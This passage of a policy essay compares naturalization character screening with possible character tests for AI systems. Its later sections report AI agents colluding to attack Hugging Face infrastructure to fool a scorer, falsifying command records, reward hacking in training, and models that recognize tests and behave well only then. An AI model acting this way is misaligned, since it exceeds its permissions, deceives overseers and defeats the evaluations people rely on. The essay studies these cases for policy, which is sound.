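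Several things could have slowed naturalization decisions. After an Afghan national was accused of shooting two National Guard members in late November 2025, the administration paused decisions for applicants from 39 countries and for people with Palestinian Authority travel documents. The pause must have reduced approvals from December onward, but they had already dropped by more than a sixth in October. In June 2026, courts threw out two memos connected with the pause, and they blocked the memos again in August. Even so, officers completed only 19,562 cases that August and denied more than 21 percent of them, according to *Legal immigration in numbers* (Esterline, 2026), an analysis for the Niskanen Center think tank.

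Applications also swung sharply, from a record 169,159 in October 2025 to 41,478 in November. The record was probably due in part to people filing early to avoid a harder civics test, which applied to anyone filing from October 20. The drop will eventually reduce approvals, but it cannot explain the January figure. Cases were then taking nearly eight months on average, so officers were mostly deciding applications from the middle of 2025, when about 80,000 people a month were filing. They also had more than 600,000 cases waiting.

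USCIS attributes the drop in approvals to the pause and to additional vetting, which includes the neighborhood investigations. Former officials told NPR that such scrutiny takes time. The New Americans Campaign (2026), which promotes naturalization, reports that some applicants from countries outside the pause have also had interviews and oath ceremonies postponed or canceled, often without explanation. Closer attention to character may therefore have cut approvals mainly by taking up officers' time, although no published figure separates this effect from the other causes.

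The doubling of the denial rate is better evidence of stricter decisions, but it has other possible explanations. In the records Ryo and Humphrey obtained, an approval is dated to the day the person became a citizen. If the monthly figures work the same way, postponing ceremonies delays approvals but not denials, which raises the denial rate. The new civics test probably contributed little by May, since most cases decided that month were filed before it took effect, and an applicant who fails once gets a second attempt before USCIS records a denial.

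### Similar applicants, different results

Officers treated similar applicants differently even before the recent changes. Emily Ryo, a law professor, and Reed Humphrey, a doctoral student, obtained USCIS records through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The records cover 2,687,101 civilian applications that 87 field offices decided between October 2014 and March 2018. Officers approved about 92 percent of them.

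*The importance of race, gender, and religion in naturalization adjudication* (Ryo and Humphrey, 2022) estimated how an applicant's chance of approval varied with race, gender and religion, after adjusting for other characteristics such as age, marital status, children and economic circumstances. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Records Reveal Bias against Muslim and Black Citizenship Applicants*, white applicants from countries without a Muslim majority had a 95.6 percent chance of approval, compared with 86.4 percent for Black applicants from Muslim-majority countries. The chance was 90.4 percent for white applicants from Muslim-majority countries and 90.7 percent for Black applicants from other countries. Women were more likely to be approved than men. White women had a 94.2 percent chance, and Black men had an 89.3 percent chance.

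The nine-point gap in approval rates means a refusal risk of about 13.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent, or roughly three times as high. Ryo estimates that more than 3,600 additional Black applicants from Muslim-majority countries would have become citizens over the period if officers had approved them at the higher rate.

The study cannot show how much of the gap comes from prejudiced officers. The researchers did not control for arrests or test results, and they used the majority religion of an applicant's country in place of the applicant's own. Ryo suggests that the vague character requirement leaves room for bias, but also that police disproportionately target Black people, which gives them longer criminal records. In that case, a scrupulous officer who only checked for bars would still refuse more Black applicants. The cause matters for reform because training officers would not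 change arrest records.

The differences between field offices are larger. With applicants' characteristics held constant, the predicted approval rate ranged from 79 percent in Casper, Wyoming, to 97 percent in Portland, Maine. These are the extremes among 87 offices, and a small office can have an unusual rate by chance, but predicted waiting times also varied widely, from 136 days in Yakima, Washington, to 266 in Houston. The odds of approval were about 14 percent lower in white-majority counties and 11 percent lower in counties that voted Republican in 2016. At the average approval rate, each of these differences amounts to only about one percentage point, so local politics and demographics leave most of the spread unexplained. USCIS formally holds that naturalization involves no discretion, which is hard to reconcile with an eighteen-point range.

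In the 2026 figures, the denial rate rose even though applicants from the 39 paused countries were left out of the count. Most of those countries are in Africa, and many have Muslim majorities. If officers would have refused these applicants more often than average, as they did in 2014–2018, leaving them out should have lowered the rate.

### When the neighbors decide

Some Swiss towns let residents decide individual naturalization applications by secret ballot, after sending each voter a leaflet describing the applicants. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, studied about 2,400 applicants in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. Because the researchers had the same leaflets as the voters, they could compare applicants who differed on paper only in nationality to see how much it mattered to voters.

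Country of origin affected votes more than anything else in the leaflet, including language skills, integration and economic credentials. In an earlier version of the study, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2011) estimated that the share of "no" votes was about 40 percent higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from richer parts of northern and western Europe. So if 30 percent of a town voted against a German applicant, about 42 percent would vote against a Turkish applicant with the same qualifications. The leaflets left out what townspeople knew personally about applicants, so some votes may have had better reasons than the data show, though it is hard to see why those reasons would follow nationality so closely.

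The voters would probably not have described themselves as discriminating. Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013) notes that 88 percent of Swiss voters in a 2008 poll opposed any discrimination by country of origin in naturalization decisions. The poll was national and came five years after the votes ended, so it did not survey the same group of people. Still, it suggests that residents' stated principles are a poor guide to how they will judge a particular person. In MIT News' *Why some immigrants get citizenship*, Hainmueller says that contact with immigrant groups can remove prejudice over time. If so, an applicant's result depended partly on how many of her compatriots had settled there before her.

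American neighbors do not vote on applications, and an officer can discount a hostile remark. But an officer applying the standards of the average citizen is supposed to consider what neighbors think. Neighborhood interviews may collect the kind of hostility seen in the Swiss votes, particularly when the questions concern general reputation rather than something a neighbor has seen.

### Whether screening predicts later conduct

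Even perfectly consistent character judgments would be of limited use if they did not predict how people will behave. Nobody seems to have tested this for naturalization by following approved and refused applicants afterward. The closest tested case is the character review that American lawyers must pass before they can practice. Like the N-400, it relies on applicants' disclosures about arrests, debts and other past trouble.

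*The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015), by Leslie Levin, Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman, examines the bar applications of more than 1,300 lawyers admitted in Connecticut around 1990, about 150 of whom the authorities later disciplined. It looks for answers that distinguished the disciplined lawyers from the rest. Some answers were associated with a higher risk of discipline, but discipline was so rare that they were of little use for identifying individual lawyers in advance.

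It is hard to predict which applicants will be disciplined as lawyers, because few ever are. Suppose that 3 lawyers in 100 are eventually disciplined, and that a certain answer on the application form doubles the risk, to 6 in 100. If examiners rejected everyone who gave that answer, they would turn away 94 people who would never have been disciplined for every 6 who would. A much stronger signal would help, but ordinary facts about people's pasts rarely provide one.

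The Connecticut result applies only partly to naturalization. Everyone in the study had passed the review, so it cannot show what rejected applicants, who may have been the worst risks, would have done. Discipline also depends on client complaints, so it misses a good deal of misconduct. The review may deter some dishonest people from applying. Immigrants are a more varied group than law graduates, which might make their records more informative. But the problem of rarity still applies, since few naturalization applicants go on to commit serious crimes whether officers approve them or not.

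Ryo and Humphrey's figures imply that some applicants refused in Casper would have succeeded in Portland. Researchers could compare later arrests among similar people who applied to strict and lenient offices. USCIS has most of the records they would need. If the people whom only the lenient offices approved behaved as well as everyone else, the strict offices would be refusing people needlessly.

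Even accurate predictions of applicants' conduct would protect the public less than they seem to, because a refused applicant normally keeps her green card and goes on living in the country. She cannot vote, and she can be deported if she later commits a serious crime, but the refusal does not stop her from committing it. Withholding property rights from an AI system would prevent much more, because the system would not already be able to own anything.

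### Fixed rules and discretion

Fixed rules, such as the three-week rule in *Repouille* and the lifetime bar for a theft with a suspended sentence, produce predictable mistakes. Discretion lets an officer avoid them, but it improves accuracy only if the officer's judgment is better than the rule, and research in other fields is discouraging. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of a formula. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts clearly did better in only a small minority of studies.

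Those studies do not quite support the statutory bars, because their formulas came from data on what had happened to earlier patients or offenders, while Congress excluded habitual drunkards because it disapproved of them. A formula for naturalization would need a record of how past applicants turned out, which officials have not kept. Until they do, no one has shown that either the bars or the officers' judgments can predict anything, though a rule at least treats applicants consistently, even when it is wrong.

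Discretion also makes it easier for prejudice to affect decisions, especially when the people deciding don't have to explain them. In 2003 Switzerland's highest court ruled against deciding naturalization by ballot, largely because voters gave no reasons for a refusal, and towns moved the decisions to elected councils. Hainmueller and Hangartner later compared about 1,400 municipalities and found that naturalization rates rose by roughly 60 percent after the change. Council members had discretion too, but they had to justify a refusal and a court could review it. They may also have been less hostile than the voters, but the increase was larger where judicial review was more prominent, which suggests that having to give reasons accounted for part of it. American officers already have to give reasons, and the gaps that Ryo and Humphrey found existed anyway, so the requirement does not solve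 the problem.

For the applicant, the greatest advantage of a rule is that she can read it before she applies. Simbeck and colleagues warn that filing can bring new scrutiny of the green card itself, so someone who cannot estimate her chances may sensibly decide not to apply. No lawyer can now tell the nurse's brother how much volunteering would make up for leaving school at sixteen. Sal Macias, the Phoenix man's lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that his advice changes "on almost a weekly basis." The tax refusals were especially unfair in this respect, because applicants learned only from the decision that a payment plan could mean refusal.

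For human applicants, it would be reasonable to publish the grounds for refusal and let officers depart from them only in the applicant's favor, with written reasons. Officers would then approve the brother, and could forgive an old theft. They would also have to approve a swindler whom nobody had caught, even if the interview left them uneasy. That seems acceptable, since he could go on swindling with a green card if they refused him. Published grounds would be riskier for AI systems. An applicant who reads the list can avoid new offenses but cannot change her past, whereas a developer could train a new model to satisfy the list.

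## What a character test for AI systems would examine

If a developer can train a model to satisfy a published list of requirements, a clean record on that list shows less about the model than it would about a human applicant. The human's record is thin evidence too. An officer sees no arrests, some tax returns and a truthful form, and concludes that the applicant has an ordinary conscience and will behave decently in situations the officer has never observed. He can infer this because he knows that most people feel guilty when they hurt someone, most had parents and teachers who spent years correcting them, and nearly all fear prison. He would need some substitute for this knowledge before drawing the same conclusion about an AI system.

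### Conscience, upbringing and fear

A naturalization officer can infer something about an applicant's unseen conduct from the conduct he can see, because people can feel guilt even when nobody is watching. An applicant who found a wallet on an empty street and kept it would probably feel bad. Current AI models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and can usually identify the choice that most people would condemn, but nobody knows whether anything in a model works as guilt does, and scientists have no agreed indicators of feeling or consciousness. An officer could more easily test how often a model does something that its own reasoning has identified as wrong.

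A model has an upbringing of a kind. After it has learned from text, its developer trains it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards some of its outputs and so makes similar ones more likely. Software does much of the rewarding by checking whether the model completed a task. If the software accepts an answer that the model got by cheating, the training makes cheating more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this happened in a training run that contributed to one of the company's research models. The training reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which became more common as the run went on. A parent can make the same mistake by praising a good grade that a child got by copying, but the child also has teachers, friends and relatives, some of whom will disapprove, while a model has only its developer.

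Fear of punishment may be the weakest substitute. The nurse fears prison because she has one life and would lose years of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took part in experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that other agents could learn from the result. Several broke or ended their own runs this way. A court's threat to shut down one such agent would probably not deter it much. An agent with a longer life and its own property might have more to lose, but this would deter it only if it was disposed to protect what it had.

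### The six criteria

Alexander and Simon's criteria for recognizing an AI system as a natural person are one attempt to say what officials should look for in a mind that they can't assume is like theirs. They suggest that such a system might need:

1. the ability to reason
2. autonomy
3. an identity that persists over time
4. sentience, consciousness or both
5. "a robust inclination to act in accordance with appropriate moral principles"
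6. the ability to make and keep promises

They leave lawmakers to decide which of these are necessary and how to measure them. The last two make up what they call moral alignment, but they think the others already involve morality. AI companies use "reasoning" to mean solving problems, while for Kant it included taking responsibility for a decision. Engineers may call a system an agent if it is intelligent, has stable goals and can affect its surroundings. Lawyers and philosophers also expect an agent to be answerable for what it does.

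A persistent identity matters because blame and promises both require someone who is still there later. Language models do badly on this criterion because one model produces billions of brief, overlapping instances. These may share a recognizable personality, but none of them remains to answer for what another promised. Alexander and Simon think a robot might qualify more easily if its own hardware stored its long-term memory and ran all of its thinking and no other system's, and if it could not be backed up.

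Officials could test the promise criterion fairly directly by asking a system to promise something, waiting, and then giving it an incentive to break the promise. An ordinary instance of a language model would fail because it would have no memory of the promise.

### Bad character and human personhood

One objection to the moral criteria is that no human being loses personhood through bad character. A murderer keeps the right to a lawyer, a hearing and protection from torture because he is a person. Alexander and colleagues hold that natural persons' rights rest on facts about their nature. If so, a bad record should count no more against an AI system's personhood than against a murderer's. Alexander and Simon cannot easily reply that AI systems deserve a stricter rule, because they reject limiting rights to humans as contrary to equality.

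The moral criteria could be read as requiring a capacity to recognize moral reasons and act on them, which is what makes a being a person in the tradition that goes back to Kant. People blame a murderer, but not a flood, because the murderer could have acted on moral reasons and didn't. On this reading, an AI system would have to be able to keep promises, even if it sometimes broke them.

This is a good reply, but it changes the test. A "robust inclination" to behave well is more than a capacity to do so, and many people lack it. A capacity is also easy to demonstrate, since a swindler who keeps his promises to his family has shown that he can keep promises. Officials looking only for the capacity would therefore hardly need a clean record. Even this weaker requirement would exclude some people if the law applied it to them. A newborn is still a person, and so is a defendant whom a jury acquits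 because he could not tell right from wrong.

Another reply is that character would matter only at the point of entry. Alexander and Simon would not strip a recognized AI person of its personhood for wrongdoing. The state would suspend the system, and a board of humans and AI persons would review its case, which could lead to release, retraining or, after a serious crime, a trial. The law would then treat it much as it treats a human offender. But an AI system would still have to pass a character test to become a legal person, which no human has to do. The best defense of that test is that a company might manufacture ten thousand AI systems with a character of its choosing, which nobody can do with human beings. This is a sound public safety argument, but a state that acts on it is granting a status on conditions, as it does with companies, and can no longer claim that it is only recognizing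 a fact.

A state could also move the moral criteria from the personhood test to decisions about membership, where humans already face them. A system that met the other criteria would then be a person regardless of its conduct, and would need a good record only for citizenship or for particular powers, such as managing other people's money. Alexander and Simon's main argument, that a state could lawfully suspend a dangerous AI person, supports this arrangement, because if they are right, the state can protect the public without denying personhood to dangerous systems.

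There is a practical reason to retain the promise criterion. The scheme relies on AI persons to report their own dangerous tendencies to a monitoring system, which would be useless if they broke their word. But states also rely on drivers to report seizures, and they revoke the licenses of those who don't.

Keeping the moral criteria also has a drawback. Alexander and Simon suggest that an "essentially unalignable" system would probably not qualify for natural personhood. That would apply even if the system could suffer. Legislators could still protect it with welfare laws, which already cover animals without making them persons.

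### Repeating the same temptation

Officials could gather evidence about an AI system that they can never get about a person. If a nurse applying for citizenship once found an unlocked medicine cabinet and took nothing, an officer who heard about it would know only what the nurse did that one time. With an AI system, officials could run the same scene a thousand times and change one detail at a time, such as how valuable the drugs were, who would suffer if they were taken, or whether a camera was on.

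Testing a model with the camera on and off could separate conscience from fear of being caught, which officers cannot do with human applicants. If a model took the drugs in none of 1,000 runs with the camera on but in 40 of 1,000 with it off, its restraint would depend on the camera, and a record of only supervised work would not show that.

Researchers can also look inside a model. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 to detect whether the model was treating a conversation as a test. But this work is still young, and nobody can use a model's internal activity to determine whether it is honest.

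### Models that recognize a test

Repetition helps less if a model can tell that the scenario is a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Early hints of it appeared in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote during a routine retrieval task that someone might have inserted a sentence to see if it was paying attention.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked it up to five questions about whether each one was a test. Their main score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

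The models' scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors, with Google's rising from 0.76 to 0.87. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), which used different transcripts, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 when the model was acting as an agent.

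Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they may be in a test. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it was scheming. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that the same model often identified the precise purpose of tests of its values. Li and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model voiced such suspicions 20 percent of the time early in training and 80 percent by the end. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention the possibility less than 1 percent of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it, so a model's silence is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test.

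These numbers measure what models can do when asked, not what they notice unasked or act on. A model might also answer dishonestly, and nobody has tested for that. The real conversations in the benchmark came from public collections, which may not resemble what companies see. Some of the detection may depend on writing style. Models from every company judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores.

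Recognition could still ruin a character test. In the residence-period example, 300 tempting opportunities without a theft put a model's rate of cheating below about 1 percent. That calculation assumed that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test. Suppose instead that it recognizes a fraction *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 × (1 − *r*) of the trials then tell officials anything, and the upper bound becomes

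3 / (300 × (1 − *r*))

If the model recognizes half the tests, the bound doubles to 2 percent. If it recognizes nine in ten, the bound is 10 percent, and if it recognizes them all, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. No published figure gives this share, *r*, and the AUROC scores suggest only that it could be high.

The nurse knows that she is under review too, for the whole five years. But she can't behave well only when an officer is watching, because she doesn't know what he will find out later, and keeping up an act in front of coworkers for that long is tiring. A model that recognized tests could behave well in them without having to keep up the act in the rest of its work.

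Officials could try to make the tests more realistic. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed building them from real conversations by removing the last reply and having another model write a new one. Li and colleagues tried a similar method and found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. Intervening inside the model looks more promising. Several groups have altered the internal activity associated with test awareness and found that this changed the model's behavior on safety tests. An examiner could suppress that activity, rerun the medicine cabinet test, and see whether the model still left the drugs alone. The examiner would need access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models, so a legislature would have to make access a condition of applying.

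### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a useful case because investigators have published so much about the agents' conduct and reasoning. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but Wijk and colleagues, from the evaluation nonprofit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

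The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the exercises, so they were not looking for those. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version did not check the method.

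A person who did this would have trouble becoming an American citizen. No court could convict the agents, but the bar on unlawful acts that reflect badly on character does not require a conviction. It allows for extenuating circumstances, and the agents had some. Many had an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. However, each agent had instructions to use one specified weakness and a warning that other approaches would fail, and the agents discussed this rule at length before working around it.

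In about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed, an agent also tampered with evidence by making it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These cases were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning in them was about the scorer. The tampering resembles what the bar on false testimony covers, since a false record would have helped the agent get a benefit, but the benefit was only a score and the agent was not under oath.

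A holistic assessment would produce some odd results if an officer applied the 2025 memo literally. Community involvement is a favorable factor, and these agents divided up work, answered each other's requests and made sacrifices for the group. Gang members do the same things, so an officer would have to ask what the community was for. Under the average-citizen standard, the officer would have to compare the agents with human citizens, because more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board joined the attack once it was under way, which made joining average behavior for an agent.

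### Who the applicant would be

Some agents declined to take part. One wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical. We won't." But most of the agents were copies of one model, and the refusal probably reflected what that agent had read before it decided, along with randomness in the model's outputs. If an officer treated each agent as a separate applicant and approved only those that refused to take part, the decisions would probably depend on luck.

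Judging the model makes more sense than judging a single instance, since a new instance is likely to do whatever the others did in the same circumstances. The research model would fail, because far more of its instances joined the attack than refused. GPT-5.6 Sol would be harder to judge, because its instances did only about 5 percent of the work and people use the same model every day without incident.

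Sol's ordinary customers get it with instructions, software controls and safety filters that the test left out. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during these exercises and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the production version of ChatGPT's software and instructions. So an officer could reasonably treat the model and its setup together as the applicant. Any legal standing would then have to end if somebody removed the setup. The officer would also be judging the restraints as much as the model's character. If the unrestrained rate were one run in ten, even a hundredfold reduction would leave 1,000 intrusions in a million runs.

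The group as a whole is a poor candidate for legal standing because it had no fixed membership and stopped when its members' runs ended, leaving nobody who could be held to an obligation. It did have a leading coordinator, which sent about a tenth of the work assignments during its active periods, and conventions for holding and vetoing actions.

### Whether the agents meant to do wrong

Prosecutors usually have to infer intent from what a defendant did, but here the investigators could read text that the agents generated while deciding what to do. OpenAI quotes one agent calling the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then adding that it was still a way to the goal. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and stopped. After a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the second agent resumed as if it now had permission.

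A hospital would not excuse a nurse who doubted a dose but gave it because a colleague with no authority told her to. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realized the activity was out of scope and unethical, but joined in to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. If a naturalization officer treated this evidence as he would a person's diary, he would find that the agents lacked good character. The same evidence would help the agents if Alexander and Simon's criteria are read as testing capacity, because an agent that recognizes an act as wrong, and sometimes refuses, has shown some of the moral capacity that a murderer has.

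The diary calls for caution because a model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what produces its behavior, and some of the agents speculated about whether the scorer could read their thoughts. Greenblatt's 2026 summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, which matters a good deal for a character test. Cotra (2026), a fellow investigator, points out in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents' techniques would have affected the logs that people read and that they could easily have turned to fooling human investigators if that had been their focus.

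Compiling such a file takes a lot of work. For this investigation, three experts spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to study conduct mostly from a single week. They could not question the research model. They relied heavily on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though it was one of the models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An immigration officer would be unlikely to accept a summary of an applicant's police record from someone so closely connected to the applicant.

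Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators of the attack to look only at July 7 to 13. Their agreement did not cover whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behavior. A character examiner would want to know all three. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had proposed soon after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack that AI companies have the "motives" behind serious incidents investigated, ideally by independent researchers, along with how those motives arose from training. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

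### What rehabilitation would mean

OpenAI's response to the intrusion resembled a criminal sentence. It quarantined the research model's weights and expanded the training meant to prevent a repeat. The new training rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible, teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents, and aims to keep them within their original permissions during long tasks.

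But most of the benefit will go to later models, while the model that did the damage stays in quarantine. The nurse's brother could not make up for a theft by arranging a stricter upbringing for his nephew. If the applicant is a model, its successors' good behavior is evidence about the developer and the new models, and a new model needs its own record.

Retraining the offending model would be closer to rehabilitation. Alexander and Simon compare retraining to court-ordered psychiatric treatment and want courts to apply their highest scrutiny to it, because changing a person's values against its will could amount to brainwashing. This worry has little legal force while the system is still property. It would be hard to know whether the retraining worked, because the developer would naturally test the model on exercises like the ones where it went wrong. The model was retrained on those situations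 and is most likely to recognize them. OpenAI itself warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. Examiners would do better to write new temptations that look different, perhaps an impossible accounting task with an unlocked payroll system, and keep them secret from the developer.

### A release that OpenAI called off

No government refuses AI systems on grounds of character, but a developer has done something similar. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. That is close to a character finding, since the objection was to the model's behavior, not its capability.

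The company made, examined and judged the applicant, and it did not have to give anyone a hearing or written reasons. It stood to lose money by refusing, so its refusal is more credible than an approval would have been. In an official system, independent examiners would matter mainly for approvals.

A check before public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the model responsible for most of it was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and it did the damage while the company was testing it. A human applicant who is refused carries on as before, and the same may be true of a model that its developer keeps using internally. A character requirement for AI systems would therefore have to apply from when a developer first gives a model tools and access to a network, not from when the developer seeks legal status for it.

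### Character that a developer writes

Some developers describe in advance the character they want. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions they should prioritize, and Anthropic publishes a constitution that it uses in training Claude. Unlike the average-citizen standard, these documents are written down, so an examiner could take each commitment, build situations that strain it, and report how often the model kept to it. The result would show whether the developer had produced the character it promised. A legislature would still have to decide whether that character was good enough for legal standing. It should not adopt the developer's document as its standard, because the developer could then weaken the standard by editing the document.

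An applicant's character can be its own even if somebody else shaped it. If the nurse's mother taught her to return lost wallets, no officer would discount her honesty for that reason. It matters more who can change the character later. The nurse has tried out what she learned in thousands of situations, keeping some of it and dropping the rest, and her mother cannot rewrite it overnight. A developer, however, can retrain a model in a few weeks to suit a new product, and the model has no control over the change.

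Officials have a reason to treat the developer's power to retrain as part of the character test, because a model that behaves well under a developer that can alter it at will is only as reliable as the developer. A legislature could require the developer to give up part of that power when the model receives legal standing, for example by getting an independent examiner's approval for any retraining that goes beyond correcting faults. Alexander and Simon's concern about brainwashing also supports limiting retraining, though they want to protect the system's interests, while the aim here is to preserve the value of the evidence about its character.

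### The developer as sponsor

American immigration law can make one party answer for another through the affidavit of support (Form I-864), a contract that a sponsor signs for an immigrant relative. Unlike a character reference, it is enforceable. Government agencies can pursue the sponsor for money, and the immigrant can sue if the sponsor fails to provide support. Divorce does not end the obligation.

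A developer could sign something similar for an AI system, promising to pay for harm instead of promising income. This would make the developer's opinion of the system more credible. Suppose a developer expects to gain $50 million if its model gets the right to hold property, and privately thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model will cause $1 billion in damage. It will recommend the model if others bear the damage, but not if it has to pay, because its expected cost would then be $100 million. Sponsorship would also answer one of the stronger arguments for the state bans on AI personhood, that companies might use an AI system's legal status to escape blame.

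A sponsor's obligations under Form I-864 normally end when the immigrant becomes a citizen, but an AI system's sponsor should stay liable after the system gains legal standing, when it has new powers and less supervision. Officials would also need to check that the sponsor could pay, as they do with a human sponsor's income, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt any developer. Insurance or a bond could cover part of the damages. A company that had published its model's weights would make a poor sponsor, because anyone could retrain a copy and the company could not reasonably answer for what the copy did.

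Liability would also make the developer want control. A husband who signs an I-864 for his wife has to support her if she loses her job, but he can't make her find another. A developer liable for everything a model did would want to monitor it, retrain it and shut it down whenever a claim seemed likely, and a system under that much control would hold very little in its own name. A legislature could cap the developer's liability and let it suspend the system in an emergency, with a prompt review afterward by someone with no financial stake.

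## Civics and language tests

The English and civics tests are the part of naturalization most like a school exam, and the civics answers are public. This would be the easiest requirement for an AI system to meet, because the system would need almost no special training.

### The American test before and after October 2025

An officer asks the civics questions aloud during the interview. Under the version USCIS introduced in 2008, officers asked up to ten questions from a public list of 100, and applicants needed six right answers. In a September notice, USCIS (2025) announced a list of 128 questions for people who filed from October 20 onward, a group that includes the nurse. Her officer will ask up to twenty questions and stop when she has twelve right or nine wrong.

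The first Trump administration had introduced almost the same test in December 2020, and the Biden administration withdrew it within months. About three-quarters of the content comes from the 2008 list. USCIS argues that twenty questions cover more topics. Its director, Joseph Edlow, called the old test "just too easy," and Senator Mazie Hirono (2025) and seven colleagues quoted the remark in a critical letter to him.

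The test now asks twice as many questions, but this doesn't make it harder for well-prepared applicants, because the pass mark is still 60 percent. An applicant who can answer 80 percent of the list had about a 97 percent chance of passing the old test and has about a 99 percent chance now, since a longer test leaves less to luck. For someone who knows only half the list, the chance falls from more than a third to about a quarter. Any added difficulty for well-prepared applicants comes from having to learn 28 more questions and from the content of those questions. One is about the purpose of the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states and the people. The League of Women Voters' *Ongoing Concerns Regarding the Implementation of the 2025 Naturalization Civics Test* (2025) reports that adult-education experts consider some of the questions college-level.

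The English requirement is modest. The statute requires applicants to be able to read, write and speak "words in ordinary usage," and an applicant normally has to read aloud one of three sentences and write down one of three. A USCIS spokesman told NPR that the agency had "strengthened" the English requirements, but the 2025 notice left the English test unchanged. An applicant who fails either part can retake it 60 to 90 days later, according to an archived version of USCIS's *The Naturalization Interview and Test*.

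### Who does not have to take it

Congress excuses some long-term residents from the English requirement. An applicant who is at least fifty and has been a permanent resident for twenty years, or at least fifty-five with fifteen years, can take the civics test in her own language. If she is at least sixty-five with twenty years' residence, she also gets an easier test, in which she must correctly answer six of ten questions drawn from a special list of twenty.

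People who cannot learn the material because of a physical or developmental disability or a mental impairment are exempt from both tests. A doctor has to certify this on Form N-648. USCIS revised its guidance on these waivers in June 2025 (ILRC, *Naturalization Update*, 2025). Two months later, it proposed a longer form and mandatory in-person examinations (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *USCIS proposes revisions to N-648 medical certification for disability exceptions*).

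Under these exemptions, a man with severe dementia can become an American without knowing who the president is, so Congress evidently does not consider civic knowledge essential for citizenship, though it expects people to learn if they can.

### The Life in the UK test

Applicants for British citizenship take the Life in the UK test on a computer. They have 45 minutes to answer 24 multiple-choice questions and must get 18 right. The government sells a study handbook but does not publish the questions. Applicants prove their English separately, usually with an intermediate-level speaking and listening test or a degree taught in English. Those under 18 or over 64 are exempt from both requirements, and officials can excuse people with long-term illnesses.

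In the early years of Britain's Life in the UK test, roughly three in ten attempts failed. Thom Brooks, an American-born law professor who had passed it himself, compared it in 2013 to a bad pub quiz and complained that the new handbook had replaced practical information about daily life with historical facts. Failing also has more serious consequences in Britain than in the United States, where an applicant who fails twice keeps her green card. Britain requires the test for settlement, so a migrant who keeps failing may never get a lasting right to stay.

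### Pass rates and citizens by birth

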